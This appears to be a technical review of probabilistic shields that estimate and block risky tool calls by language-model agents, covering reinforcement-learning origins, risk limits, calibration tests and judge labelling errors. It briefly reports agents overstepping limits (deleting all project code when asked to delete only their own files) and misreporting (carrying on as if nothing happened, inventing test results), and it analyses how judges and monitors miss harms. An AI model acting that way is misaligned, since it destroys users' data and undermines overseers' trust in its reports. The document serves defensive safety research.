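# Calibrated Risk Estimates for Probabilistic Shields on Language-Model Agents

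## What a probabilistic shield does and which number it needs

A probabilistic shield is a safety component for agents, meaning software or machines that choose their own actions. It runs outside the agent, checks each action the agent proposes, and blocks or changes the action when the estimated chance of a forbidden outcome (a violation) is too high. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and early tests used arcade games and simulated warehouse robots. Researchers have recently begun adding shields to language-model agents.

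A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that acts through tool calls. The model writes a short structured request, such as a command to refund an order. A surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such program, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their side effects, such as modifying files, running commands and calling outside services. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer but may be unable to recover a directory that an agent has deleted.

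A shield for a language-model agent checks a tool call before the surrounding program executes it. In an example from *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for tool-using agents, the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago and receives a message that the shield blocked the booking. MENTOR uses deterministic rules to decide what to block. Such rules are not enough when the same call is harmless in most situations and disastrous in a few. In those cases a shield needs a risk estimate, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the call leads to a violation. In reinforcement learning, a program can compute this probability exactly because the designers start with a model of the environment.

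### Shields in reinforcement learning

The model is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each possible next state for every pair of state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone, where the states are the cells of a grid over a city. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it into 5B, where there is a building. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a violation here means reaching a cell with a building.

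The original shield for reinforcement learning, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), permits no violations. The designer supplies a safety requirement in a formal language and a coarse, finite model of the environment. The model has no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do. An algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game and computes the states from which the agent can avoid violations forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

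Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres. If the tank behaves as described, the shield prevents every overflow and interferes only when an overflow is possible. The guarantee no longer holds if the real inflow can reach three litres a second.

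Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second version suits language-model agents because it works on an agent whose behaviour is already fixed and which needs no information about the shield.

Few environments let an agent avoid all risk. A drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will behave erratically, so a shield that bans all risk might keep it on the ground.

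### The probabilistic version, step by step

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) put probabilities back into the model and allowed small risks. Their main test was Pac-Man, where a violation means a ghost catches the player.

1. Record how the ghosts move in small mazes and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. Combine these with the actual maze into a Markov decision process that holds only what matters for safety, which is where everyone stands and whose turn it is. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man eats cuts one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².
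3. For each action open to the player, run a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities of events in such a process. It returns the probability of capture within the next ten steps, on the assumption that the player makes the safest choices from then on. That is the action's risk.
4. Compare this risk with the lowest risk among the available actions, and block the action if it is too far above.

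The prose of the paper describes step 4 as blocking an action that raises the probability of a violation by more than a threshold. The formal definition is a ratio. An action *a* in state *s* passes if

ρ · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any action available in *s*,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Jansen and colleagues write δ for it, but the Greek letter ρ keeps it apart from the risk limit δ, the largest violation probability a shield accepts for an action. The two also run in opposite directions. A higher ρ makes the shield stricter: at ρ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at ρ = 0 everything does.

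Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a crossing with three corridors (the probabilities here are invented). If it goes left, there is a 10% chance that another vehicle turns in, and then even the safest driving ends in a collision 10% of the time. Otherwise there is no danger, so the risk of going left is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it goes straight, the other vehicle turns in 20% of the time with the same consequences, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If it goes right, the vehicle turns in 50% of the time, and the corridor is so narrow that 20% of these encounters end in a collision, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. With ρ = 0.4, the shield allows any action whose risk is at most 2.5 times the lowest risk, here 0.025, so it allows left and straight and blocks right.

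A fixed limit of 0.05 would have given the same verdicts and is easier to explain to a customer. But if the warehouse is crowded and the three risks are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.60, the fixed limit blocks every corridor and leaves the robot with no permitted action. The ratio avoids this because the safest action always passes, an advantage Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) describe in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a fixed limit with a difference. Where no action meets the limit, it allows those whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest.

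| Rule | Quiet day (0.01, 0.02, 0.10) | Crowded day (0.30, 0.33, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, ρ = 0.4 | left, straight | all three |
| Difference, κ = 0.05 | left, straight | left, straight |
| Fixed limit, 0.05 | left, straight | none |

The ratio rule can give odd results. On the crowded day, it allows an action with a 60% chance of collision because that is only twice the safest action's 30%. When one action is perfectly safe, the rule blocks every alternative with any risk, for every ρ above zero.

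All three rules judge one action at a time, and the risk in step 3 is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not. Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 overview describes a chain of four steps, each with a risky action that leads to a bad state 10% of the time and an alternative that never does. The total risk must be at most 10%, and an agent meets this requirement if it takes the risky action only once. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still be careful afterwards. An agent that takes it every time ends in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

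Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any total limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can keep every agent under the limit without interfering with some agents that would have stayed under it anyway. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a fatal option. If the limit is 50%, an agent that would take the fatal option in only one room is acceptable, but an agent that would take it in both is not. The shield observes the agent in only one room, so it can't know what the agent would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues do construct shields that keep the total under the limit, but these sometimes block agents that would have stayed within it.

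In games, the method works well against dangers that fall within the number of steps it looks ahead. In Pac-Man with one ghost in a small maze, Jansen and colleagues' shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues computed the risks during play instead of beforehand, looking 15 steps ahead in a two-player version of Snake. Their shielded player lost no games to collisions and won about 96% of games, against 54% for the unshielded one. In both cases the programmers knew the rules of the game.

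### When a neural network supplies the probabilities

A car with a camera has no such list of states, only pixels. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, therefore let neural networks estimate a few safety-relevant facts, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, and write the rest as logical rules with probabilities attached. From these a program computes P(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in state *s*. The shield then has no threshold. It changes how often the agent takes each action:

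π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × P(safe | *s*, *a*) / P_π(safe | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the original policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and P_π(safe | *s*) is the average safety of the policy's choices in that state. The shield makes actions safer than this average more likely and less safe ones less likely. Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, as measured by the same P(safe | *s*, *a*).

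That last condition matters because an inaccurate detector can make the shield's output wrong even when the rules are correct. In the paper's example, the network puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates into one. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the network wrongly reports 0.2 for the same obstacle, the same arithmetic gives 0.82, and the logic cannot detect the error. Suppose the original policy accelerates half the time and the other actions are, for simplicity, perfectly safe. The shield then reduces accelerating to 22% of choices with the correct input, but only to 45% with the wrong one.

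In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness of the method, which usually looks only one or a few steps ahead. They train a second estimator on observed transitions to predict whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, will finish safely. Learning this estimator during training cut violations by 87% on their larger map compared with an agent that chose the same manoeuvres unshielded. But they assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so the result doesn't show what happens when the input probabilities are inaccurate.

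This family is the closest precedent for language-model agents among the shields from reinforcement learning. A language model asked how likely a command is to destroy someone's data plays the same role as the obstacle detector, and its errors would affect the verdict in the same way.

### What an agent in a file system or a customer account lacks

Step 2 of Jansen and colleagues' construction needs a list of states. The state of a file system includes the contents of every file, the permissions, the running processes and whatever other machines are about to read. The state of a customer account includes a billing job that will run tonight and even what the customer meant. Nobody can write such a list, and a program that had one would still need the transition probabilities. Counting can supply these for the ghosts, which behave in a large maze much as they do in a small one. There is no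 comparable count for the chance that clearing a folder removes the only copy of something. Outside services add more uncertainty because, as *Agentao* acknowledges, the surrounding program cannot guarantee that a service will behave correctly after the program authorises a request to it.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls known safety dynamics a strong assumption and notes that most shielding methods make it. Some researchers instead learn a small model from records of past runs, as *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does for a file-system sandbox, but a sandbox is very different from a company's live systems.

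The list of actions is missing too, and this matters for the choice of rule. A language-model agent typically proposes one call out of an endless number of possible ones, so "the safest available action" has no obvious meaning. One could count stopping and asking a person as an action. Its risk will usually be close to zero, though, and the ratio rule would then block nearly everything else. What carries over most naturally is the plain fixed limit: block the call if the estimated probability of a violation exceeds δ. The old objection, that a fixed limit can leave the agent with nothing to do, loses much of its force when stopping is nearly always possible. (Not always: halting halfway through a database migration can itself do damage.)

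With the fixed limit, the shield's decision depends entirely on the risk estimate. The estimate has to come from a source other than a model checker, possibly a world model, which predicts the state of the environment after an action and is usually a language model here. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail built around a lightweight world model, lists calibrated risk over several time horizons among the requirements for intervening at run time.

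### Calibration and discrimination

Risk estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies. About 2% of the actions given a risk of 2% lead to a violation, and the same holds at 10% and 40%. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate actions that lead to a violation from those that do not. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen action that leads to a violation has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

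The table shows ten invented tool calls by a customer-service agent. A violation is a change to the account that the customer did not want. Three forecasters, A, B and C, estimated the risk of a violation for each call in advance.

| Proposed call | Violation? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | no | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| List past refunds | no | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Read delivery status | no | 20% | 1% | 0% |
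| Search the help pages | no | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Open an invoice | no | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Correct a phone number | no | 20% | 1% | 40% |
| Change the delivery address | no | 20% | 1% | 40% |
| Refund an order | no | 20% | 1% | 40% |
| Merge two accounts | yes | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| Cancel a subscription | yes | 20% | 4% | 40% |

Forecaster A gives every call the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that would lead to a violation if executed. Two of the ten calls did, so A is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination (0.5). B ranks the calls perfectly and scores 1, but its numbers are far too low, because both of the calls it put at 4% went wrong. C is calibrated at both of its levels (none of five calls went wrong at one, two of five at the other) and separates the calls fairly well, at 0.81. Ten cases are too few to establish any of this for a real forecaster, but they are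 enough to show what a shield would do.

With a risk limit δ of 5% and A's numbers, the shield blocks all ten calls, eight of them false alarms. With C's numbers, it blocks the five calls that change something, giving three false alarms and no misses. B ranks the calls best of the three forecasters, but with its numbers the shield blocks nothing and lets both violations through.

Many published figures also measure discrimination. *DreamGuard* reports that it steps in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. That is useful to know about a guardrail, but it does not show that actions the system assigns a 3% risk go wrong 3% of the time, which must be true for a 3% limit to be meaningful.

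If the estimates are calibrated and the shield executes only actions whose estimated risk is at most a fixed limit δ, then the share of actions that go wrong at each level of estimated risk equals the estimate. So the share over all executed actions is at most δ. Without calibration, this bound is not guaranteed, as B's column shows. A shield that compares a probability with a limit therefore needs calibrated estimates, especially near and below the limit.

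The threshold can also be set using the outcomes of similar past calls, which would have made B's numbers usable. Those outcomes would show that harmful calls start somewhere between 1% and 4%, so the threshold could go there without treating the numbers as probabilities. Conformal methods do this with a guarantee. Conformal risk control, for instance, uses past actions with known outcomes to pick a threshold that keeps average harm under a chosen risk budget, α, however good or bad the score is. It needs only a score and labelled outcomes that resemble the future ones. A poor score leads to more false alarms. In A's column, every call has the same number, so the only way to stay under a small budget is to block everything.

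## Defining the harmful event and the risk limit

A shield's designer has to define the violation before anyone can estimate its probability. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete all pre-2022 project exports from its shared storage. The violation is that data the company did not ask to remove is lost for good.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because they don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

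### Making the violation checkable

Each part of the definition needs a rule. "Data" has to cover both files and their contents. Among the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, Zhong and colleagues found that overwriting and other bad writes were more common (44%) than deletion (39%). "Did not ask to remove" needs a rule for unclear cases, such as a 2021 export that someone edited last week.

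The definition of "for good" must specify when and where to check for a file. Suppose the storage system keeps deleted files in a trash folder for 30 days. A wrongly deleted file can be restored at first, but the loss is permanent on day 31 unless somebody notices before then. In reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. The check should therefore take place on day 31. A violation has occurred if a file outside the request, or its earlier contents, can no longer be found in the storage, the trash or a backup.

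A rule about commands is easier to write. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) contains one for permanent deletion, which lists commands that count, such as `git clean -f`, and actions that do not, such as pausing a service. Anyone can apply the rule by reading the command. But the shield needs the probability of an outcome, and the rule describes only a type of action. In the storage example, it would flag permanent deletions that the user requested and allow an agent to move the wrong folder to the trash.

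### Harm from one action or by the end of the task

Suppose the agent is about to make the tenth of 50 deletions, and each has a 0.1% chance of destroying something the user wanted. The risk from this deletion alone is 0.1%, but the risk of a violation by the end of the task depends on what the agent does next. If it stops after this deletion, the risk is still 0.1%. If it makes the remaining 40 deletions as usual, the risk is 1 − 0.999⁴¹, or about 4%. If it instead deletes everything it can reach, the risk is close to 100%.

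Shields in reinforcement learning usually assume the safest continuation after an action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that assuming the worst continuation would give a stricter guarantee, because the shield would block an action whenever some later behaviour could make a violation too likely. Heck and colleagues tested both assumptions in shields that track risk as the agent acts. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as one that bans all risk, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

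Assuming that the agent will behave as usual after an action is more realistic, but the action's risk then includes harm from later actions. In the storage task, listing a folder before the tenth deletion would also get a risk of about 4%, and a shield with a 1% limit would block it. The risk would also change whenever the company replaced the agent's model. The problem is worse for tasks without a fixed end, because the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often one. Jansen and colleagues therefore look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

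For a shield on individual tool calls, the most useful definition of the harmful event is harm that the call itself causes, checked on day 31. *DreamGuard* uses a similar idea when it marks the first hazardous step of a run, the earliest one whose action would trigger a concrete hazard if executed. The per-call definition leaves out harm that arises only from a combination of actions, such as switching off backups and then deleting files.

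### From one action to a whole task

If each of *n* actions has a violation probability of δ, and they go wrong independently, the chance of at least one violation in the task is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

| Limit per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions | 50 actions, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1% |

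A limit of 1% per action allows a violation in about two out of five 50-action tasks. To hold the risk for the whole task to 1%, the limit per action has to be about 0.02%, or one violation in 5,000 actions.

The last column uses the union bound, which does not assume independence. The chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. Two invented cases show how dependence can change the task's risk. In the first, the agent has a 1% chance of misreading the date format, and if it does, all 50 deletions are wrong. Each deletion has a 1% risk, and so does the whole task. In the second, half of all tasks include exactly one folder that the user wants to keep, equally likely to be any of the 50. Each deletion again has a 1% risk, but the task has a 50% risk, which is above the 39.5% given by the formula that assumes independence.

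Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that the formula still gives an upper bound without independence if each action's risk stays under its limit given that nothing has gone wrong earlier. The second case fails this condition because the risk of the last deletion rises to almost 2% after 49 harmless ones.

Li also measured how often failures coincide in a two-stage system that detects network attacks. The correlation between the stages averaged 0.30 but was close to zero on one dataset. Auditing both stages together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the sample was large enough, but a looser one when the sample was small. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the union bound to several layers of safety checks on one agent.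 If the layers share a language model, they may fail together, which leaves the bound valid but pessimistic.

Most calls in a storage task only read, so splitting the 1% equally over 50 actions is wasteful. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method from reinforcement learning, allows unequal shares as long as their sum stays within the limit for the whole run and a safe fallback policy can take over. Suppose the agent makes 45 reads with a risk of 0.001% each and five deletions with a risk of 0.1% each. The total is 0.545%, which is within the 1% limit even though each deletion has five times the equal share of 0.02%.

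A shield can also keep a running total of the risk an agent has taken. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes such a method for language-model agents. It rejects any step that would exceed the remaining risk budget, and the agent has to propose another. If a step would use up the budget exactly, the method allows it and then ends the workflow. By contrast, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores risk already taken, to keep the computation manageable.

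### Who decides whether harm occurred

Checking the environment automatically is the most direct way to label outcomes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares the files before and after a run and marks the run if a file is missing that the agent was not asked to delete. This catches a deletion whatever command the agent used. For the storage task, the company would need to record the files and their contents before the task and check them again on day 31.

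The inventory is important because a deletion can be hard to detect from the final state alone. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a language model read-only access to the environment after an agent had finished and asked it to look for harm. The model missed one deletion because it could not tell the deleted file from one that had never existed.

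More often, the language model acts as a judge that reads only the transcript of the agent's actions and messages. In two test environments with 66 confirmed harms, Setia and colleagues' transcript judge found 53%. Together with a judge that inspected the environment, it found 94%. The transcript judge often treated the actions it read as acceptable, and in 27 of its 31 misses its explanation mentioned authorisation, instructions or routine work. However, on a benchmark that includes harmless runs, the judge that inspected the environment raised 14 false alarms in 86 cases, against 6 for the transcript judge.

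Transcripts are also unreliable because the agent writes part of them. In 68% of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Human annotators can use context that a written rubric leaves out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people recorded far more safety events in telecom conversations than either of two language-model judges did. One cause was that the rubric left unclear whether an agent that hands a risky action to a person has behaved safely or failed its task. In retail conversations, whether people or a judge recorded more events depended, in at least one case, on which annotator served as the reference.

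*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, labels each action from the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. Annotators may not look at later states, which keeps information about the future out of the training labels. Although the estimator must not see the future, its labels have to include harm that comes later. Suppose an agent moves the wrong folder to the trash, which permanently deletes its contents after 30 days. The current screen shows no permanent harm, so the label would be "harmless" and would stay that way after day 31. The benchmark avoids much of this problem by using tasks in which the harm can be identified at a single step.

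Their automated judge is biased toward missing some harms and flagging some harmless actions. Under its instructions for agent mistakes, it must answer "no harm" when the evidence is insufficient and treat the final confirmation of an irreversible deletion as harmful in itself. In the storage task, it would miss delayed losses and flag deletions that the user requested.

### What label errors do to the measured rate

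Suppose 100 of 10,000 deletions are violations, a true rate of 1%. A judge that misses one violation in five and never raises a false alarm finds 80, so the measured rate is 0.8%. If a company adjusts its shield until the measured rate is 1%, the true rate is 1.25%. If each task consists of 50 independent actions, about 47% of tasks then include at least one violation, instead of 39.5%.

False alarms can push the rate the other way. If the same judge also flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless deletions, it adds 99 cases, and the measured rate rises to 1.79%. More than half of the "violations" are then harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation:

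measured rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate, q₁ the share of harmful cases that the judge flags and q₀ the share of harmless cases that it passes. Solving for θ corrects the rate:

θ = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.0079 / 0.79 = 1%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from cases that people have also labelled.

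When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in q₀. If the company believes that q₀ is 0.985 when it is really 0.99, the corrected rate drops from 1% to 0.37%. If it believes that q₀ is 0.98, the corrected rate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is q₀ + q₁ − 1, so the rate is unstable when the judge is weak. Comparisons between systems can also be wrong if the judge's error rates differ from one system to the other.

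Judges can substantially undercount or overcount unsafe responses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which compared a judge with human labels on 200 chatbot answers, the judge missed 13 of 112 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged one safe answer. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, the judge missed only 2 of 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. The unsafe rate was 34% by the judge's labels and 21% by the human annotator's. A company therefore can't assume that its judge's rate is an upper or lower bound on the true rate without checking it against human labels.

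The correction fixes only the overall rate. Suppose the 20 missed violations all look routine, as Setia and colleagues' results suggest they might, and so fall among the 9,000 deletions that the shield rates as low risk and allows. The judge finds 10 violations among these deletions, a rate of 0.11%. Including the 20 it missed, the true rate is 0.33%, three times as high. Risk estimates can therefore match the judge's labels perfectly and still be too low.

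### Choosing the limit

The limit should depend on how bad the violation is. Under a simple rule from decision theory, if a violation costs *H* and a false alarm costs *F*, blocking is cheaper on average when the violation probability is above

*F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose a false alarm takes $2 of an employee's time and losing the only copy of a folder costs $10,000. The limit is then 0.02%. For a wrong deletion that an administrator can undo with $200 of work, it is about 1%. The two events need separate definitions and limits, which a single harm label doesn't allow. Feng and colleagues' benchmark sorts its tasks into medium, high and critical risk, but the threshold depends only on a "harmful" or "harmless" label, so a medium harm counts as much toward the risk budget as a critical one.

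The rule also assumes that only average costs matter. A 1% chance of losing a million dollars has the same average cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company might not survive the million-dollar loss. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* limits the tail risk of the total cost over a workflow, which gives more weight to rare, very bad outcomes.

A per-action risk limit must also be absolute to support a guarantee about the whole task. A relative threshold doesn't cap each action's risk, so it gives no per-action bounds to add up into a bound for the task.

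The designer also has to choose the denominator of the harm rate. Feng and colleagues report harmful executed steps both as a share of all steps and as a share of executed steps. On the harmful half of their benchmark, CORA's rates are 4.37% and 5.34%, so it would meet a 5% limit only by the first measure. The gap between the two rates can grow as a shield blocks more steps. The risk limit δ applies to executed actions, so it should be compared with the second rate.

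Because violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the violations a shield prevents. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls would lead to a violation, and the shield catches all of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless calls. It then interrupts the user unnecessarily about 50 times for each violation it prevents. Real safeguards can have much higher error rates. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones.

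Zhong and colleagues describe users who respond to frequent approval requests by approving everything without reading or switching the checks off. A risk limit that is too low can therefore lead to more harm than a higher one. They propose instead a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. If the company's storage worked this way, an ordinary deletion could not cause a permanent loss before someone reviewed it, and the shield could apply its strictest limit to the few actions that bypass the review.

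## Testing whether a risk estimate is calibrated enough

Once a company has defined the violation and chosen a limit, it can check a shield's risk estimates against what happened. This check is routine for common events, but when a violation follows one call in 200, the standard summary figures can look excellent even if the estimates are useless.

### The standard test

1. Record the estimate for each proposed call before the call runs, and add the outcome later (on day 31, in the storage example). A blocked call has no outcome, so the company must let the agent run without blocking for a while, somewhere it can undo the damage.
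2. Put calls with similar estimates into groups.
3. In each group, compare the average estimate with the observed rate, the share of calls that led to a violation.
4. Plot each group as a point, with the average estimate on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. This plot is a reliability diagram. Calibrated estimates give points on the diagonal, and a point above it means that the estimates were too low.
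5. Summarise the gaps in one number.

The table shows an invented result for 10,000 calls, 50 of which led to a violation.

| Estimated risk | Calls | Violations | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| 5% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 20% | 100 | 11 | 11% |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between estimate and observed rate, weighted by the number of calls in each group. Here it is

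0.8 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0029.

The result depends on the grouping. A common choice is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. The first bin would then hold 9,900 of the calls, with an average estimate of 0.43% and an observed rate of 0.39%. These figures are close because the lowest estimates, which are too low, offset those at 5%, which are too high. The calibration error drops to 0.0013, although the estimates are the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that such choices can change which of two methods looks better. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, form the groups with isotonic regression, a method described at the end of this section, so the tester doesn't have to choose them.

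The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and lower is better. Groups are useful for splitting it into three parts, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out:

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*y*ₖ − *y*)² + *y*(1 − *y*)

Here *w*ₖ is the share of calls in group *k*, *x*ₖ the group's estimate, *y*ₖ its observed rate and *y* the base rate. The first part measures calibration and is zero when every group's estimate equals its observed rate. The second measures discrimination and grows as the groups' observed rates move away from the base rate. The third depends only on how common violations are. For the table, the sum is 0.000118 − 0.000130 + 0.004975 = 0.004963.

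### Why the summaries fail when harm is rare

Almost all of that score comes from the base rate, which no estimator can change. Two predictors that ignore the call, each used with a limit of 1%, serve as a comparison for the estimates in the table.

| Predictor | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Violations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates in the table | 0.0029 | 0.00496 | 19 of 50 |
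| Always 0.5% | 0 | 0.00498 | none |
| Always 0 | 0.005 | 0.00500 | none |

The predictor that always gives 0.5% has the lowest calibration error but no discrimination, like forecaster A in the ten-call example. Even the predictor that always gives 0 has a calibration error of only 0.005, which would pass for excellent in most fields. The Brier score ranks the three predictors sensibly, but their scores differ only in the fifth decimal place.

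Real data show the same pattern. *ITU-DESC* (2026) tests a dementia risk score on an outcome that 513 of 50,041 people had. The Brier score was 0.010, and a model that gave everyone the average risk would also have scored 0.010. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the first score to the second, using unrounded values, so 0 means no better than predicting the average risk and 1 is perfect. It was 0.035 for the dementia score and is 0.0025 for the storage table.

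A low calibration error is not reassuring either. *TCE* (2023) compares five models on a data set of web pages in which one class is rare. Several had small calibration errors, but none was well calibrated on the paper's own measure, which uses statistical tests. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests that the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, may be useful in safety applications. But in the storage table, the largest gap is in the 20% group, where the estimates are too high and a shield with a 1% limit blocks the calls anyway.

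Squared error also penalises overestimates of a small risk more than underestimates by the same factor, even though the underestimates are what let dangerous calls past the shield. Suppose a call's true risk is 0.5%. An estimate of 5% adds about 0.002 to the expected Brier score, while an estimate of 0.05%, also wrong by a factor of ten, adds about 0.00002, a hundred times less.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scores that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. An error at probability level *t* gets the weight (*t* + ε)^−α. With α = 0, the score is ordinary squared error. With α = 2 and ε close to zero, a tenfold underestimate is penalized almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is exactly zero. The score remains "proper",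 so reporting the probability one believes still gives the best expected score.

When Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating very small probabilities in small language models, the best method depended on α. A method that tended to overestimate could rank first when underestimates were penalized more heavily, but not when both errors were penalized about equally. They conclude that overestimates may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risks. However, they could compare each estimate with a known true probability, which a company that sees only one outcome per call cannot do.

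### The condition a shield needs

A shield's risk estimates are calibrated enough if, among the calls with an estimate at or below the limit δ, violations occur no more often than δ. The estimates don't have to be calibrated over the whole range. Above the limit, estimates that are too high cause false alarms but no harm. This condition is also easier to check in use than full calibration, because it covers only calls that the shield lets through, and these have outcomes.

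*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) proves that the violation rate among executed calls equals their average estimate plus the average amount by which their true risk exceeds the estimate. With a 1% limit, the shield in the storage example executes the 9,500 calls in the two lowest groups. Their estimates average 0.242% and fall short of the true risk by an average of 0.084 percentage points, so the violation rate is 0.326%. The condition holds by a wide margin, even though most of the estimates were half the true rate.

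The same estimates fail with a limit of 0.1%, because the shield executes only calls in the lowest group, where violations occur at twice the limit. The expected calibration error is 0.0029 in both cases, and about 70% of it comes from calls that both shields block.

A stricter version applies the condition at every level of risk. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires that events a model predicts to be safe with probability *p* turn out safe at least that often. The storage estimates don't meet this standard because of the lowest group. A company that expects to change its limit later should prefer the stricter version, because estimates that pass it will pass at any limit.

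One-sided conditions favor caution without limit. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) acknowledges that its tests never reject a model for being too conservative. An estimator that gives every call a 50% risk passes such a test, because the shield executes nothing. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be reported with the result.

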